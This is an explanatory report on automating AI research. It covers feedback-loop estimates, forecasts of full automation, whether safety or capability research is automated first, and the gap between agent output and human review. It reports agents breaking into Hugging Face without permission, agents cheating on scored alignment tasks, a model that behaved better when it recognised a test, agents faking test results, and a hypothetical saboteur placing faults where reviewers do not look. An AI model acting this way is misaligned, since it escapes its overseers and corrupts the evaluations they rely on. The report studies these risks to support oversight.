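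Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for the middle quantity, the productivity gain per point, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, or a doubling every eight points. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

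The staff's estimate was probably too high, which supports the conclusion. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period. If most of the gain came with the last few models, the current rate could already be above 15 per cent.

The threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold. The tenfold figure would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. But research inputs may have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish their spending figures, which would reduce the uncertainty.

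Two months later, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This makes the 9 per cent look out of date, but it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's supply of chips and staff was growing throughout. If the loop were self-sustaining, progress would keep accelerating without that growth.

### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasters have brought their dates forward since METR's report, but they are forecasting different things. The most detailed recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project. Several of its members had worked on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario set in that year. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

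In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. A company reaches this point when it would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Because the definition compares AI alone with people alone, people might still contribute to the work at that point. Lifland's own median had been about 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

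| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could plausibly build its own successor with no person involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028, but not in 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
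| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues' main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI now speeds up progress. Extending the trend in Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028, and most of the other methods gave dates in between. Nearly all these methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so the results don't independently confirm one another. If Anthropic's true acceleration were near the bottom of METR's range, much of the reason for moving the forecast would disappear. Before the report, the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration as large as the group now infers.

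Governments have been more cautious about dates. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister on 30 November that AI could greatly speed up its own development in 2027. According to Inc. Russia, the institute acknowledged it does not know when this will happen or how large the effect will be. It said shortages of computing power and training data could slow this acceleration, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

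The forecasts also depend on what people think AI research is like, and more data may not change their minds. In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

Both groups could explain away evidence against their views. At the time, AI models were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame clumsy software that developers would soon fix. Similarly, the growing share of automated tasks could mean that progress was compounding, or that AI was using up the tasks that are easy to describe and check and would reach the hard ones sooner. CSET concluded that new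 data on automation might not be enough to settle the disagreement.

Lifland's revision shows that data can change a forecast substantially. But his group already worked with a model in which automation speeds up progress, and they used METR's figure to judge how far along they were. Someone who expects the next bottleneck to stop the process could accept the same figure and keep their forecast. Some of the indicators that CSET wants to collect would test such expectations more directly, including whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do, and how much computing power companies give to experiments designed by AI. The second would also show how far companies trust AI's judgement.

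### Starting later

The main argument for a later start is that it gives people time to prepare. Safety researchers could solve more problems, developers could build and test tools for checking AI's work, and governments could set up institutions that can respond. Eth and Davidson want safeguards in place before companies automate their research, because it may be too late to introduce them once there are clear signs of an explosion. In the example with quarterly reviews, a year's delay adds four reviews before the climb starts. This helps most when the climb is fast. At r = 2, the extra reviews nearly double the number the board gets before the software has improved 32-fold, while at r = 0.7 they raise it from nineteen to twenty-three.

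This assumes that people would use the time well, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI did more safety work during 2026, but that work grew faster after the company's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The incident may have drawn more attention to safety than a quiet year would have. The reason for the delay also matters, because companies will spend the extra time trying to reach full automation if it proves difficult, but can move people and chips to safety research if they agree to wait. Even then, a delay helps only with work that researchers can do on the systems they already have.

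Companies might also keep accumulating chips during the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose one company's capacity grows at that rate both before and after full automation, research effort rises in proportion to chips as well as software, and r is 2. If full automation starts today, the five doublings take about 10 months instead of 17, because the number of chips is no longer fixed. If it starts a year later with software of the same quality, they take about four months.

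| Start | Reviews before the start | Length of the climb | Reviews during the climb | 32-fold improvement reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 10 months | 3 | Month 10 |
| In 12 months | 4 | 4 months | 1 | Month 16 |

On these assumptions, waiting a year postpones the end of the climb by only about six months. The board gets five reviews instead of three, but four of them come before there is any fully automated research to review. The wait would postpone the end by the full 12 months if the stock of chips stopped growing during that year. Its growth might slow somewhat on its own, because companies pay for chips with revenue and investment, and a delay in releasing better models could reduce both. Cunningham and colleagues note that even small obstacles to releasing models would slow the growth of revenue and computing power.

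### Starting earlier

The accumulation of chips is also the strongest reason to prefer an earlier start. Starting earlier, when a company has fewer chips, means it can run fewer automated researchers on the first day, and the world has longer to react before there are very many. The first such systems might also need a lot of processing. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI needs thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. If chips were scarce, this stage could last long enough for people to learn from it, whereas a company with plenty of chips would pass through it quickly.

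The chance to learn from weaker systems is a less convincing reason to prefer an early start, because an AI system must reach roughly the same level of ability to do all of AI research, whatever the year. An earlier date means fewer copies of the system, each about as capable. People can also learn from weak systems without full automation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from able to run a research programme alone, but OpenAI still learned from the incident.

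The claim that an early start would lead to slower progress is the hardest to assess. Starting early would mean having fewer chips, so the first doubling would take longer. But Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the limits of what a given set of chips can do. They therefore think an explosion is more likely if full automation arrives early, because more room for improvement would remain and r would be more likely to still be above 1. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

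So the case for waiting is strongest if chips stop accumulating and people use the time for work they can do in advance, such as securing computer systems or building tools to inspect results. It is weaker for problems that appear only in more capable systems, because people would then face those problems during a shorter period of rising capability. The starting date is also unknown. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the decisive events come later.

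## Why it matters which kinds of work are automated first

A single date for full automation leaves out that AI overtakes people at some kinds of work years before others. In 2023, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar proposed following each field separately. In their account, a field starts in a human period, when people clearly outperform AI and get little or no help from it. It may then enter a "cyborg period", when people and AI have different strengths and work best together. If AI keeps improving, the field reaches an AI period, when people add nothing or get in the way. Kulveit and Hadshar placed chess, go and shogi in the AI period, and thought programming, trading and visual art were probably in cyborg periods. They allowed that a cyborg period could be very short or skipped entirely, and that some fields might never reach an AI period.

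The fields considered most important include AI research, safety research, persuasion, and coordination (people's ability to reach and keep agreements). These fields affect each other. For example, an AI system that was very good at persuasion could make a line of research unpopular before anyone had tested it.

Kulveit and Hadshar sketched three trajectories. In two of them, AI automates coordination faster than AI research. Governments and companies might then use AI to negotiate limits on AI development while human researchers are still doing much of that development, and a coalition might become strong enough to enforce the limits. In the third, AI research is automated first, so AI systems quickly become more powerful while governments negotiate at their old pace. It would also help to automate safety research before the rest of AI research. Kulveit and Hadshar doubted that anyone could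 predict the actual path, so they put more weight on getting better at correcting course.

### Whether it is too late afterwards

Kulveit and Hadshar expect the mixed periods, when people and AI work together, to be decisive. People working with AI can do more than before, and they can see more clearly what very advanced AI will be like. Once AI is clearly ahead, they write, it may be too late to change the trajectory. They think this is true in general, but that for any particular field it probably depends on the order in which kinds of work are automated.

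Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still write the rules and ban computer help in tournaments. They kept control of the game because a chess program has no power over anything else. AI research is different because it produces the systems that work in every other field. Persuasion and coordination are different too, because people would need those abilities to decide to halt AI research and carry out that decision. If AI far surpassed people at research but governments still negotiated well and controlled the data centres, those governments could stop the research without understanding it. If AI was also shaping most of the public argument about stopping, their decision would be a much weaker check.

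People can currently return to an earlier model, retrain a faulty one or pause. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that none of these options would clearly remain if a system far more capable than people had the wrong aims and resisted correction. But the philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), notes that people could in principle still supervise automated researchers significantly more skilled than they are, and step in when they found a problem. Whether people could still correct mistakes therefore depends heavily on whether the systems accept correction. Making them do so is a task for safety research, so it is especially important whether safety or capability research is automated first.

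### Putting protection first

Differential technological development applies the same thinking to technology in general, and can mean holding back dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom also proposed that if scientific and technological work continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. Sandberg replies in *Differential Technology Development* that steering technology can still be worthwhile, because the order in which technologies arrive can change how much harm they do. For instance, there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

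In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea into advice for governments and funders. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal power plant. Defensive technologies reduce its harm without changing it, as new encryption methods can protect secrets from future quantum computers. Substitutes, such as solar power, provide the same benefit with less risk.

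Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in month 24 and the protection against it in month 36.

| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Time unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| All research goes twice as fast | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| All research goes half as fast | Month 48 | Month 72 | 24 months |
| Only protective research speeds up, by half | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |

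Changing the overall speed of research changes the length of the unprotected time but never removes it. Faster research looks safer in this example, partly because the example leaves out the time people need to put the protection to use. If that takes six months at any research speed, there are 12 unprotected months when the speed doubles and six in the last row.

Order matters more than total speed when the protection acts directly on the danger and the harm done before the protection arrives is hard to undo. Order matters less if nobody can design the protection until the danger exists. Cars, for example, spread slowly enough for people to see how they caused injuries and develop safety features in response.

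According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the policy also requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Foresight can fail badly. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and American engineers later used it for a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks the policy works best for simple technologies with direct effects and worst for general-purpose ones, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. AI is among the most general technologies. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

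The policy needs less cooperation than a ban, which fails if a single developer defects. A protective technology needs only one willing funder, even if all the others mistakenly think it worthless.

### Why capability research may come first

Carlsmith describes one feedback loop in which better AI speeds up capability research and another in which it improves people's ability to handle AI safely. He worries most about the first loop taking off while safety research still depends on a small number of slow human researchers. His essay is about alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

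One reason to expect this case, according to Lermen, is that automated researchers improve fastest when they can try something, get a score and try again. Programming and mathematics provide such scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best published result rose from around 20 per cent in 2024 to over 85 per cent by early 2026. Alignment research has few comparable measures, because qualities such as honesty or willingness to accept correction are hard to define, let alone score.

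Lermen's further claim that a model can't fake high performance is too strong, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. But a model that only appears to program well will disappoint its users. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that companies can ultimately check capability against revenue, while alignment always depends on fallible human judgement.

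A model that only appears honest may go undetected for a long time, because a capable model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 1 per cent of transcripts, but its internal activity showed signs that it recognised the test in about 29 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed this internal signal, misbehaviour increased modestly, so some of the good behaviour in the tests had depended on that signal.

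*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a related argument. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Capability research has fuzzy tasks too, but it usually aims at something researchers can measure directly. Alignment researchers can't test a dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as weaker models and artificial tests, and judge what the results imply. An automated researcher trained to win human approval will tend to keep making the mistakes that reviewers miss, because reviewers reject the others.

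### Safety work that has a score

*Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* points out that much safety research is ordinary engineering which, like other AI research, involves writing and debugging complicated code, using computing power and finding good training data. Carlsmith adds that many alignment experiments need less computing power than capability experiments. Researchers can also examine and alter a model's internal workings far more easily than a neuroscientist can study a brain.

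Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic and UC Berkeley in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to train it out of a small, publicly available model. After four other agents surveyed the research literature, each of the five proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared the results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

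For each failure, the program used three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved on each:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60 to 80 out of 100 had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The program took the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which multiplies them together and then takes a root, so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third scored zero. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

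The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top-scoring method for each also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the trained models behaved better in almost every comparison. But the failures didn't disappear, and in two later runs on sycophancy the complete system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

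For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents overtook the human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly due to luck. A second comparison is better evidence of what was scarce. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. On problems that already had a score, advice from experienced researchers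 made no detectable difference.

The last experiment was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to address all ten failures at once in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt reached an alignment score of 65 per cent with only 2,400 training examples. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the score covers only the ten failures.

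Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the count includes only the cheating that an AI monitor noticed.

### What the ten failures leave out

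All ten failures were well known, and people had chosen and validated public benchmarks for them before the agents began. For a new failure, or one too rare to appear in ordinary tests, such agents would have no benchmark score to improve. Half-hour training runs also suit problems that show up quickly. If a model starts to mislead its users only after days of independent work, each fix could take days to test. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They didn't test whether the gains would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a company would normally do.

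So the experiment refutes the broad claim that safety research is hard to automate, but it supports the narrower claim that automation happens where results can be scored. If agents rapidly improve everything that has a benchmark, a company could report impressive progress on safety while making none on the unmeasured problems. OpenAI's count of workweeks spent on safety does not separate measured from unmeasured work either.

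Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its results. In the easiest cases, they check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and what its explanation predicts, and further experiments or mathematics can correct their mistakes. In conceptual research, they can only think about the question and argue. This group includes philosophy and some alignment work, such as identifying new threats or deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe. It doesn't include relativity, despite its originality, because physicists could test its predictions.

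People have a poor record of settling conceptual questions, so they would find it hard to tell whether an AI system had answered one well. Mistakes on these questions may also do more harm. A company can repeat a failed training run, but a flawed argument that a system is safe could lead it to release a dangerous one. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand cases, but if they share a false assumption, that could rise to once in ten. Bowkis and colleagues regard judging how far such mistakes overlap as one of the hardest parts of a safety assessment. The overall conclusion can be wrong even when each test is correct about what it measures.

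Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. He thinks AI could first automate the alignment research that people can test, and that this research could then improve the methods for judging the rest. For instance, researchers might plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people find errors they had missed. The weak point is that success with planted errors may not carry over to real ones, where nobody knows the answer in advance. Carlsmith proposes studying how well AI systems carry skills from easy problems to harder ones that people can still check, and using the results as evidence about problems that people can't check.

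Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck comes earlier in the process, in turning a vague concern into a question precise enough to investigate. For example, researchers worry about "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Before anyone can build a test for this, someone has to define it and check that the definition captures the original concern. AI can suggest 20 definitions, but Africa thinks a person still has to recognise the right one. Researchers in three of the five programmes he considered said they hadn't found the right precise questions.

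In March 2026, he forecast that AI might roughly double people's productivity at this work over the next 18 months, with no sudden leap. He expected clearly specified technical work to be almost fully automated within six to twelve months. That now looks early, since in October OpenAI's agents still failed at, or needed help with, about two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. He may have been too cautious about mathematics. He tentatively expected well-defined theoretical work to be automated six to twelve months after experimental work, and cited a best score of 37.5 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. By September, OpenAI was reporting 98 per cent on a corrected version.

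FrontierMath problems are fully stated from the start, so this progress doesn't contradict Africa's main claim. He acknowledges that he has little numerical evidence for that claim and knows of no good benchmark for the skill. He also says the claim could be overturned if someone finds a quick way to test whether a definition makes correct predictions, or if good research judgement turns out to be a skill that AI acquires through better general reasoning. The experiment by Chen and colleagues can't settle the matter, because its questions were already precise when the agents started.

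### The same experiment with two different questions

Suppose an AI company has developed two new sets of training data. One is meant to make its model better at fixing bugs in large programs. The other is meant to make the model admit when it has cut corners, such as by skipping a check it was told to perform. Testing either set takes the same engineering. Agents train one copy of the model with the new data and one without, then compare them.

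| Stage | How would a person know the programming answer is right? | How would a person know the honesty answer is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question | A repair is good if the program then works | She must first decide what counts as cutting a corner, and what counts as admitting it |
| Design the experiment | She uses old faults with repairs that engineers have confirmed | She sets tasks that tempt the model to cut corners, and has a separate program record when it does |
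| Run it | She checks that both copies had the same amount of training | She makes the same check |
| Analyse the result | She tries the model on faults discovered after its training | She tries new temptations, and also has to find out whether the model recognised the test |
| Rely on it | Users complain if their programs still fail | A shortcut that the model hides looks like a job done properly |

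The middle of the table is nearly the same for both questions, and agents could do most of that work. The differences are at the beginning, where Africa sees the bottleneck, and at the end, where the company relies on the answer outside the experiment.

Suppose the honesty experiment goes well, and the trained model admits 80 per cent of its shortcuts in the tests. The company then uses the model for 1,000 jobs, and the model reports cutting corners in 40 of them. The company can't tell from those reports alone how many other shortcuts the model hid. If the model is as honest at work as it was in the tests, it cut corners in 50 jobs and hid 10. If it recognised the tests and admits only 20 per cent of its shortcuts at work, it cut corners in 200 jobs and hid 160.

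A reviewer could test whether the model is honest by examining a random 100 of the 960 jobs in which it reported nothing. She should find about one unreported shortcut if the model is honest and about 17 if it isn't. This test would work, but it requires 100 careful reviews by someone who can recognise a shortcut the model has tried to hide.

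## How automation outruns human review

Checking 100 jobs for hidden shortcuts takes a reviewer many hours and considerable skill. Automation gives her more to check, and because agents do the work she used to do, she gets less practice at it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too advanced for experts to understand.

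### How much of the work people can read

Suppose a team's reviewers have time to read everything it produces. Agents then multiply the output by eight, which is roughly how much the daily volume of merged code grew at Anthropic. If the reviewers work the same hours at the same speed, they can now read 12.5 per cent of it. A tool that lets them read three times as fast raises this to 37.5 per cent. For a team that used to read everything,

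share read = growth in reviewing hours × growth in reading speed ÷ growth in output

With the tool, the reviewers read three times as much as before the agents arrived, but more than 60 per cent of the work still goes unread. If output triples again, the share they read falls back to 12.5 per cent.

Reviewing hours can change too. Chan and colleagues point out that agents free researchers from routine coding, which leaves them more time for oversight. Suppose review took up a fifth of researchers' time and agents free another two fifths. If researchers spend all the freed time on review, their reviewing hours triple. But automation could also lead a company to employ fewer researchers.

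| What changes after output grows eightfold | Reviewing hours | Reading speed | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same | Same | 12.5% |
| A tool speeds up reading | Same | × 3 | 37.5% |
| The same tool arrives, but half the reviewers leave | × 0.5 | × 3 | 18.75% |
| The same tool arrives, and researchers spend their freed time on review | × 3 | × 3 | 100% |

An eightfold rise in output doesn't have to leave most of the work unread. In the last row, the team could read slightly more than it produces. Whether a company reaches that point depends on how it uses the freed time. Chan and colleagues warn that the time may go into capability research, which speeds up progress and creates still more to oversee.

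Reviewers may also have to hurry. Anthropic has predicted that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck in AI development. A company racing its competitors would then have an obvious reason to shorten review.

### Choosing what to read

Reviewers can do much better than these percentages suggest if they know where to look. Suppose agents make 800 changes to a company's code in a week, and 40 of the changes contain a serious fault. The reviewers have time to read 100 changes, an eighth of the total, and they notice every fault in what they read. If they pick changes at random, they will find about five faults. But if 30 of the faults are in the 100 changes that affect training runs or security permissions, reviewers who read those changes will find three quarters of the faults.

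This stops working when faults turn up in unexpected places. If agents start making a new kind of mistake that is equally common everywhere, the 100 high-risk changes will contain only about five of the 40 faults, so the reviewers do no better than chance. If an agent sabotaging the work learned which changes people read, it could put its faults in the others, and the reviewers would find none. They also wouldn't know that anything had changed, because a week with hidden faults would look the same as a week with no faults.

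A small random sample can help reviewers notice faults where they don't expect them. Each week, the reviewers could read 80 high-risk changes and 20 chosen at random from the other 700. As long as the faults are where the reviewers expect, only ten of those 700 will be faulty, and the random sample will usually include none of them. If the faults spread out evenly, 35 of the 700 will be faulty, and the sample will have about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one in the first week and about a 95 per cent chance within three weeks.

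Bodkin and colleagues make a similar calculation for audits that test whether staff understand their own work. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits, so they recommend also looking for signs of risk. These numbers barely depend on the total number of contributions, so a company whose output grows eightfold can discover a widespread problem with about the same number of random checks. But it needs eight times as many to catch the same share of individual faults, and a single act of sabotage in a large training run could matter more than hundreds of ordinary bugs.

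### Mistakes and their stakes

How much review a company needs also depends on how often its agents make mistakes. Chan and colleagues list fewer mistakes as one of the effects of more capable AI that could narrow the oversight gap. They also say AI might make more mistakes than people do, because it lacks the ability for a task, because someone tampered with its training data, or because it learned reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

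A large improvement in reliability may not offset the growth in volume. Suppose people used to make 100 changes a month, five of them faulty, and reviewers caught all five. Agents now make 800 changes a month, which are faulty half as often, so there are 20 faults. Reviewers who read a random 37.5 per cent of the changes can expect to find seven or eight faults and miss the rest. To get back to five faults a month, the agents would have to be wrong one eighth as often as people were.

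The mistakes may also be harder to see. Automated research could use mathematics that its reviewers don't know. Bodkin and colleagues list cases in which agents left work incomplete or faked the results of failing tests. They also list misunderstandings that start with the person. A researcher may forget to mention an important condition, and the agent will then competently build the wrong thing. If such a flaw gets into a trained model and someone notices it, the company may have to train the model again.

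Each decision can also matter more. If AI research speeds up, the person who approves the next model's training run may be approving a much larger change in what AI can do than the last model brought. And if companies need far fewer researchers, that person may be one of only a handful who make such decisions. Chan and colleagues regard this as a loss of oversight for society, because those few people would face limited checks inside or outside the company.

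### Better records than people leave

Agents are in some ways easier to oversee than human colleagues. They leave detailed logs and often written reasoning, and researchers can record what happens inside the model as it works. A company can also monitor agents continuously, something human employees would not accept.

People still have to interpret the records. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that developers who try to explain a complex system often provide more information than people can process. People may then give up on understanding the system and either trust their intuition or follow the AI's advice blindly. A complete log is most useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators know what to look for.

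In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. METR's August report on the incident describes a very large group of agents that exchanged messages and worked together without permission. METR could use records to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning afterwards, but people had not followed all this activity as it happened. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to realise that its own agents were probably responsible. These agents were taking a test, not doing research, but a company would have the same difficulty following that many agents as they ran experiments.

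In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, who teaches technology policy at Tufts University, proposes measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. This is a useful addition to measuring the share of work that people read, because reviewers could read every log within a month and still be too late to stop a break-in that lasted a weekend.

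### Review in open-source projects

AI companies don't publish figures on how closely their staff read what agents produce, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public code. Their data cover 224 organisations that develop AI at least partly in public and 2,135 repositories, or shared collections of code, on the website GitHub. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. In each quarter they examined between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can review before someone merges them into the shared code.

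Bodkin and colleagues separated changes with traces of AI use from changes without any. A third group came from 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. The researchers call these accounts "fleet operators" and define them by volume, regardless of AI use.

| Type of change | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
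|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | about 78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI use detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.44 |
| Fleet operators | about 50% | 20% | about 1.8 | 0.80 |

People still review most changes from ordinary contributors. The gap in review rates between changes made with and without AI disappears when projects with more regular contributors count for more in the calculation. For fleet operators, the share of changes reviewed by people fell sharply, though it stayed higher, at around 40 per cent, in projects active throughout the study.

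The rate of comments changed much more. In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate was 46 per cent of that on changes with no detected AI use and 36 per cent on changes with detected AI use. New projects joining the data do not fully explain the fall, since the figures for the 332 continuously active repositories were 52 and 36 per cent.

Excluding fleet operators, the study's monthly figures imply that reviewers' total comments roughly doubled, from about 18,000 a month to nearly 37,000. The number of lines in the changes people reviewed grew almost fivefold. In 2026, reviewers left about 1.1 comments on each change they reviewed, down from 1.45 before. Over the same period, the average change grew from about 370 lines to 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Most of the fall in comments per line therefore comes from changes getting longer.

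Comments are also an imperfect measure of understanding. A careful reader who finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, so better code attracts fewer. An automatic reviewer may already have dealt with the small problems, or the human reviewer may have privately asked an agent to explain the code. The line count includes generated files that nobody needs to read closely. A reviewer can also leave ten comments about layout without understanding what the code does. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a fall in comments doesn't prove a loss of understanding and that a steady rate doesn't rule one out. They treat the figures as a reason to look more closely, partly because a 2014 study of three software projects found that participation in reviews predicted how many defects appeared after release.

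The problem may be larger or smaller at the big AI companies than in these projects. The companies use AI much more heavily, which suggests a larger problem. The study found AI use in only 17 per cent of the projects' changes by spring 2026, though the true share is higher because some tools leave no trace. On the other hand, a company can make careful review part of the job, and its reviewers can ask the colleague who made a change to explain it in person, which would leave no comment to count. Much of a company's research also consists of experiments that never become changes to shared code.

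### Researchers who no longer read the code

Bodkin and colleagues collected statements from people at these companies about how they work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models. "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," he added. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts on X as roon, wrote that there was really no choice but to have one copy of Astra read what another had produced. roon thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee quoted in one of the company's reports described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

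Remarks from three individuals can't show how common the experience is. A July 2026 document by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, gives more evidence of company practice. Cherny set out a series of steps by which organisations adopt AI and placed Anthropic on the third. According to Bodkin and colleagues, development at that step is automated and people manage by exception, intervening only when something seems wrong. At the fourth step, which Cherny said Anthropic was working towards, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and Claude starts most of them.

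Leaving code unread can be reasonable. Programmers once wrote instructions close to the ones a processor carries out. Today they write in more readable languages, a program called a compiler translates their code, and almost nobody checks the translation. Chan and colleagues use this change as an analogy for how automation might help oversight, since the newer languages let people build more complicated software that still does roughly what they intended. Researchers might similarly stop reading code and concentrate on goals, tests and results.

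But programmers can ignore a compiler's output because compilers rarely make mistakes and because the program already specifies what should happen. An agent often starts from a vague request and has to decide what the person meant. Agents also fail far more often than compilers, as OpenAI's success rates show. The analogy may hold in the future, but agents would have to become far more reliable before it justified leaving their code unread.

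### Losing the skill to check

People who stop doing a job may also lose the ability to judge whether others do it well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when the work requires the most skill. Automation can therefore make a system harder to oversee even as it leaves people less to do. In AI research, Chan and colleagues expect people to lose the detailed knowledge of code and systems that they need to spot errors.

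Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 programmers who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and to write code that retrieved records and handled any that were missing. A randomly chosen half had access to a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write correct code for both tasks.

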